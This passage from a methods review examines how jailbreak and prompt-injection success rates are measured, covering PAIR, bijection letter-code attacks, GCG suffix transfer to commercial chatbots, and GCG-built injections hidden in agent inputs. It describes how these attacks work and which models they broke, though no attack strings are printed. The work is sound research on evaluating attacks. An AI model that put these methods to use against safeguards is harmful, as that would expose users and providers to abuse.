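If the judge tends to mistake a particular attack string's failures for successes, that string is likely to be selected and then to score well again, even on fresh requests and targets. People should therefore read a sample of the responses to the selected string.

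### The best configuration

Most automated attacks have settings, and many papers print only the result for the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to print beside it:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union Coverage = requests that at least one configuration breaks / all requests

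Researchers tested two families of attack on small open-weight models with 100 requests. In PAIR, a second model revises the prompt after each refusal. They combined three sets of instructions for the second model with one, two or three rounds of revision, which gave nine configurations. Bijection learning teaches the target an invented letter code and then makes the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code changes and how many examples the target sees, which gave 36 configurations.

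| Attack and target | Best | Mean | Sensitivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Of the 100 requests, the best configuration missed between 18 and 33 that some other configuration broke. The coverage figures for PAIR combine the three sets of instructions at three rounds. Reporting only the best rate overstates how well a typical configuration works and understates how many requests the whole family can break.

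Coverage rises with the number of attempts, so a fair comparison would run the best of the 36 bijection settings 36 times. Sensitivity depends on which settings the researchers include. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 settings never worked, and leaving them out lowers sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.59 even though the attack is the same.

In the bijection results, the best setting on each of the three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't in code. On Mistral-7B, no setting that changed any letters got above 28%. Without a baseline rate for plain requests, it is hard to say what the attack added.

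The main recommendation, to report every configuration tested and the requests each one succeeded on, still seems right. Some papers already report part of this. *AB jailbreaking* reports a success rate of 93% for the data set as a whole and 55.7% for the average variant of an attack. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* reports a headline rate of 97.14%, but this pools four attacking models and nine targets, and counts a request as a success if any pairing reached the highest harm score. The rates for single attacking models ranged from 12.86% to 90%.

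### Rebuilding published attacks

If lucky responses had raised published success rates much, the rates should fall when somebody repeats the experiment. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks as programs, then ran each program with the original paper's data set, target and settings, and with its judge where feasible. The rebuilt attacks scored on average 0.26 points higher than the papers had reported. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged just under 6 points, ignoring sign. They also checked four of the programs by hand against the papers' descriptions, and all four passed.

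The average is slightly inflated because attacks that scored more than 10 points below their published rates got an extra round of repairs, while those that scored too high did not. Judging by the six attacks that got the extra round, the average would otherwise have been about 2 points lower. The gap would still be small, so the published rates seem broadly repeatable under their original conditions. However, repeating an attack with the same data set, target and configuration does not remove the effect of any selection that went into choosing them.

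### Targets and requests

Changing the target matters far more. The reported rates for the 30 attacks average 84%, and nearly all were measured on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 on ten models with a single judge. The average was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. One attack ranged from 0% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B. These rates are for methods rather than fixed prompts, since many of the attacks adapt to each target. Someone free to choose the targets could report almost any rate, though the lower average on GPT-5.1 is no sign that anyone hid bad results, because that model came out after most of the papers.

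Researchers are tempted to present a new attack with weak targets, which raises the success rate, or a new defence with weak attacks, which lowers it. Selecting targets and attacks by a rule fixed in advance removes much of the temptation. Maple and colleagues ranked open-weight models by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Developers got 14 days' notice and could have kept a result out of print only if the model's licence or terms of use forbade benchmarking.

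Excluding requests can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tried 73 jailbreak prompts on a small Gemma model. Twenty runs timed out, and 49 of the other 53 succeeded. The success rate was 92% for completed runs but 67% for all prompts, and it could have been as high as 95% if every run had finished. Readers can calculate all three figures because the paper reports the timeouts.

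Replacing requests or prompts is also fair if the tester discloses it. When an attack in the MLCommons benchmark produced an invalid prompt, Maple and colleagues replaced that prompt with a valid one from another attack in the same category. This is suitable for testing models, but it would overstate the success of an attacker who had only the first attack.

### Screenshots and unpublished failures

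The examples printed in a paper are often its most striking successes. Suppose an attack works on 5% of requests on each of four commercial chatbots, and a tester tries 50 requests on each. The chance of at least one success is 92% on any one chatbot, and the chance of at least one success on every chatbot is 73%. The paper could then show a screenshot from all four, and a casual reader might think the attack is reliable. These screenshots are legitimate proof that a weakness exists. To show typical results, the tester should pick examples at random and include failures.

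Attacks that never transfer may not lead to a paper. No study seems to have measured this publication bias directly for jailbreaks or transfer attacks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, warns that the bias could make defences look more effective than they are, but doesn't estimate its size.

The nearest evidence comes from other fields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that 93% of the 82 articles in their review claimed to beat standard methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. It also cites a psychology study in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results,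 compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. These figures show that bias in published results can be large, but they can't be used to correct a transfer rate.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of systems that route work between AI models, compares how often papers at named journals or conferences report an improvement with how often preprints do. The same comparison could provide a rough test of selection for publication among attack papers, but it would miss experiments that nobody wrote up.

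### An attacker also picks the best

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal would keep the best rate alongside their two measures. They say the strongest argument against their proposal is that a real attacker tries many strings and keeps the one that works best, so the best rate may seem to be the right figure to report.

In the example with 20 equally good strings, though, no attacker has a success rate of 36%. An attacker who reuses the winning string on new novels succeeds on 20% of them. An attacker who tries all 20 strings on every novel succeeds on up to 99%, if the strings succeed independently and the attacker can recognise the right ending. A maximum describes a real attacker's chances only after the tester has confirmed it on new cases.

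The tester also has to account for the effort spent on the search. Finding the most successful string took 500 attempts on B, during which B's provider might have noticed the attacker. An attacker who can't risk that could choose the string on A, but then the tester must choose it on A too. *SoK* measures the effort behind an attack as the tokens and time spent on making a prompt, including the tokens used by helper models. For a published maximum, the total should also include the effort spent on strings and settings that the tester tried and discarded. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that *SoK* compares, 20 rate attacks by success rate alone.

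### Withheld attacks

Readers can check many of these choices only if they have the attack strings, which researchers sometimes withhold because criminals could use them. MLCommons withholds the names of its attacks, the finished prompts and the code. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the attacks on another model, look for near-duplicates among them, or check whether the judge misclassified the responses.

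A written description of an attack is a poor substitute for its code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from the papers' text alone and again with the authors' code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, against 77.0% in the papers. The 86.3% is unusually high because Fang and colleagues chose some of the five for having beaten their published rates by the most. If an attack rebuilt from its description fails, the reason may be only that some details were missing. Most academic attacks don't have this problem, since *SoK* lists public code for 28 of 34.

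A private test set keeps developers from training on its strings, as long as its holder can test models without revealing the strings to the models' providers. This is one reason version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark covers only open-weight models. MLCommons keeps full records for authorised auditors, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack programs. A review by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing.

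A tester who can't release the strings can still publish the result for each request, the number of strings tried and the rule for choosing among them. Maple and colleagues also suggest confidential appendices, checks by third parties and timestamped submissions. For example, before the run, the tester could publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file of attacks. An auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has changed it. The auditor can't tell from the hash how many other files the tester tried first, so a log of every run is also needed.

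## Checking a published transfer claim step by step

One of the best-known transfer claims is that a nonsensical suffix made on open-weight models can also jailbreak commercial chatbots. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the GCG search and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Later papers report much lower rates, some of them zero. How much these results disagree depends on what each rate counts.

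### What the 2023 rates count

The researchers made three suffixes, each with 500 steps of search on 25 harmful requests. They made two on a pair of Vicuna models, using different random seeds, and the third on those models plus a pair of Guanaco models. They joined these three to make a fourth. They tested all four suffixes on 388 requests not used in the search. In this table, "one suffix" means the third, which was made on all four source models.

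| Target | Version | Plain request | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0301 snapshot | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0314 snapshot | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| "Claude 1" | claude-instant-1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | not given | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | not given | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Some of the paper's headline figures don't match these results. The introduction gives 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, while a later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The results give 46.9% for GPT-4, a difference of 26 requests that the paper doesn't explain. The 2.1% for "Claude" covers only Claude 2, and the introduction leaves out the 47.9% for the older model. The OpenAI snapshots' names date them to March 2023, but the paper gives no test dates for any target.

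The success rule is also unclear. Zou and colleagues counted a response as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which they say may take human judgment to decide. Meade and colleagues, who later repeated part of the work, describe the original scoring as a check for refusal phrases. The two rules can give different results, since a phrase check would count a confused reply as a success. Zou and colleagues say the joined suffix often made GPT-4 ask for clarification, and they treat this as a reason for the suffix's lower success rate on that model. This suggests that somebody read at least some of the responses.

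The last column gives the share of requests on which at least one suffix worked. For each request, the researchers tried the suffixes in turn and stopped at the first success. On GPT-3.5, the joined suffix alone worked on 79.6% of requests. On GPT-4, three of the four suffixes had success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If they had succeeded independently, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65% of requests. All four together reached only 46.9%, so they tended to work on the same requests.

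Each plain request to the GPT and Claude models got one attempt, at temperature 0. Repeating the requests would have changed little at that temperature, so a fairer control would replace the four suffixes with four random strings. The paper has no such control, but it tests a simple instruction about how to begin the answer, which succeeded on 13.1% of requests to GPT-4. On that model, the single suffix scored 21 points higher than the plain request, but only 16 points higher than the simple instruction.

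PaLM-2 had more chances to fail than the other targets. The researchers ran it at temperature 0.9 and counted a success if any of eight responses complied, so trying four suffixes allowed up to 32 responses per request. If the eight responses are independent, the 36.1% success rate for one suffix could correspond to a single-response rate anywhere from 5.4% (if every request is equally hard) to 36.1% (if some requests always succeed and the rest never do). With only one response per request from each model, PaLM-2 might prove more resistant than GPT-4, reversing their order in that column.

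The 2.1% for Claude 2 represents eight requests, with an interval of about 1% to 4%. Claude 2 fulfilled none of the plain requests, so eight successes are enough to show that the suffixes can work on it, if the judge scored them correctly. The paper's screenshot of Claude 2 doesn't show this, because the conversation began with a word game that prepared the model for the request.

A language model wrote the requests from a few examples, and they are repetitive. Meade and colleagues counted 25 requests in the original collection that contain the word "bomb". The ordinary confidence intervals treat the 388 requests as independent, so they are too narrow.

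### The test on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues tested whether such suffixes transfer universally. They took three sets of source models from the original paper, made three suffixes on each set, and tried all nine on 13 open models. They averaged over the three suffixes from each set instead of counting a success if any one of them worked. They judged responses with Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, and reported the gain over the plain baseline. They used only 25 requests, the same ones they had used to make the suffixes, which should have made transfer easier.

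The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B-Chat, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. All three models had been through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The suffixes worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which had not been through this training.

None of the three resistant models fulfilled any of the plain requests either, so a gain of zero means the attack never succeeded on them. With 25 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 11% if success depends mostly on the request. Llama Guard's tendency to flag harmless answers would raise the rates, so it can't explain the zeros. But the researchers cut responses off after 64 tokens, so the judge may have missed harmful text that would have come later.

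Besides preference training, the models differed in their system prompts. Llama 2 and Starling had a prompt telling them to be safe, while the prompts for MPT and Guanaco didn't mention safety. OpenChat-3.5-7B had the safety prompt without the preference training, and the suffixes failed on it too. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma resisted without any system prompt. Transferred suffixes also worked on Saferpaca-7B, a version of Llama 2 that had learned safety only from example answers, even though the researchers had trained it with the same safety prompt. Preference training therefore seems the better explanation for most of the pattern, though perhaps not for OpenChat.

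Suffixes made directly on the resistant models often failed on them too. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the average gain was only 4 points. The zeros therefore reflect the limits of this search, which had up to 24 hours per suffix, as well as the strength of the models. Meade and colleagues say they don't claim that transfer to such models is impossible.

### What the two papers disagree about

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the original ones. When they went back to the 388 requests and the check for refusal phrases, they got similar success rates on four open models. With the phrase check, they also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

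They object to the claim that such transfer is reliable and universal. They call a search unreliable if most runs fail to produce a good suffix, and they call transfer inconsistent if a suffix from one source set fails on most other models. A search can fail both tests and still produce a suffix that works very well on GPT-3.5.

The runs varied a great deal. Meade and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments in which the source and the target were both Llama-2-7B-Chat. On new requests, the best of their three suffixes succeeded 59.7% of the time, but the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The original paper had reported 84% from a single suffix. (Meade and colleagues say that they used 100 new requests, but 59.7% can't come from exactly 100.)

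The GPT-4 result is harder to explain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also failed to reproduce GPT-4's original rate and, to some extent, PaLM-2's, and it gives patches by OpenAI and Google as the most plausible reason. Meade and colleagues likewise warn that the commercial models may have been patched without their knowledge. They draw few conclusions from these models because they can't see the filters or system prompts.

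A patch is plausible because Zou and colleagues showed the companies their results before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* reports that the companies took preliminary measures against the attacks. Outsiders can't rerun all the original suffixes to check, because the researchers withheld some of them (The New York Times, 2023).

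Blocking the published strings would not stop new suffixes made by the same method. *AmpleGCG* (2024), which introduced a model trained to write suffixes, also tested ordinary GCG suffixes on later snapshots. These succeeded 6% of the time on the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, 12% on the January 2024 snapshot, and never on the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. The newer snapshots may have been more robust, but the scoring may also have been stricter. Its follow-up, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), lists two of these rates beside results judged by a trained classifier and GPT-4.

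The number of suffixes matters here too. On the January 2024 snapshot, the ordinary suffixes had a 12% success rate, while the suffix-writing model reached nearly 100% with many suffixes and an added opening phrase. With 200 attempts, it succeeded on 6% of requests to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and 16% of requests to GPT-4o from May 2024, so newer models were not always harder to break.

### Prompt injections made on Qwen3-4B

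In June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reported low transfer to commercial models for another kind of nonsense text. The researchers used GCG to surround a plainly written instruction with nonsense, then hid the result in material that an agent would read while working. They made all the injections using one small model, Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and others meant to work on many.

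| Target | Single-task injections | Many-task injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The paper reports about 25% to 36% retention for transfer within the Qwen family, but those figures are success rates. The retention rates are 35% to 76%.

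These are conditional transfer rates. From 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, the researchers chose 20 in which an injection had worked on Qwen3-4B, the source model. Over all 80 pairs, the single-task injections succeeded only 23.0% of the time on that model. If none of the other 60 pairs transferred, the 24.7% rate on Qwen3-32B would fall to about 6% over all 80. Each cell in the table comes from 480 attempts on only 20 pairs of tasks.

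The results can't serve as a third point on a curve from 2023 to 2026, because an injection often doesn't have to overcome refusal training, and success in the agent study required a particular action rather than a harmful answer. The injections also came from a single source model, and the researchers acknowledge that using several, as Zou and colleagues did, might improve transfer to other model families.

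Under this success rule, even the best automated search run directly on GPT-5 produced injections that worked only 4.7% of the time, so a transfer rate below 2% is weak evidence of how well the two models' weaknesses match. The 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often Gemini followed the same instructions without the nonsense, which may have added little.

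### The three studies side by side

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues | *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| Source | Two or four models | One, two or four models | One model |
| Requests | 388 new ones | The 25 used to make the suffixes | 20 task pairs that worked on the source |
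| Success | A reasonable attempt, or no refusal phrase | Llama Guard flags the response | The agent carries out the attacker's action |
| Counting | Any of four suffixes in the headline rates | Average of three suffixes | Average of four injections, six runs each |
| Plain baseline | Reported separately | Subtracted | Missing for Claude and Gemini |
| High result | 86.6% on GPT-3.5 | Some gain on MPT and Guanaco | 36.0% on Qwen3-32B |
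| Low result | 2.1% on Claude 2 | No gain on three models | Below 2% on three models |

Some of the gaps come from measurement alone. The rate on GPT-3.5 rises from 47.4% to 86.6% only because three more suffixes count. Comparing the 86.6% with an average from Meade and colleagues means comparing an at-least-once rate with a one-shot rate. The gap between the best and the average suffix on Llama 2 also comes from what the researchers chose to report.

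Differences between targets within a study are better evidence about the models, or at least about the systems around them. Zou and colleagues sent the same suffix to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 at the same temperature, and it worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1.8% of requests to Claude 2. Judge error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. In the injection tests, a program checked the outcome, so judge error can't easily explain why the same injections worked regularly on the larger Qwen models and hardly ever on GPT-5.

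The reason the models differ is less clear. GPT-3.5 may have been easy to break, or it may have been an unusually good match for the source, because Vicuna's makers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues suspect that the match mattered, and suggest testing this with models trained to imitate Claude or GPT-4. The later imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues supports their suspicion, but it didn't involve these models or suffixes. In October 2025, Ball and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, wrote that suffix transfer was well established but that the field still lacked a rigorous analysis of when and why it happens.

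The agent study has a similar gap. It concludes that transfer depends more on model family than on size, but all the targets in the family were open Qwen models and all the others were commercial systems. Stronger safety training or hidden filters in the commercial systems could produce the same pattern. Testing the injections on open models from other families would help separate these explanations.

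The published results also don't show why the rate on GPT-4 was lower in the later test. Meade and colleagues used different suffixes, different requests and a different way of counting from the original test. The model or its filters may also have changed, and they don't name the snapshot they used. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate.

### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They add that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without detailed records. For a reader to be able to check a transfer claim, the report has to state:

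- the source models, how many attacks the researchers made on them, and how they chose which to report;
- the exact version and host of each target, its system prompt, any known filters, and the dates of the tests;
- the list of requests, and whether the researchers had used any of them to make the attacks;
- the success rule, the judge, and the judge's error rates on each target;
- the number of attacks and responses that each request got, and the temperature;
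- the baseline rate for plain requests with the same number of attempts;
- whether the rate covers all the attacks or only those that worked on the source, and how often those worked again when retested there;
- which providers had seen the attacks before the test, and when;
- the result of every attempt, so that readers can recalculate the rate in other ways.
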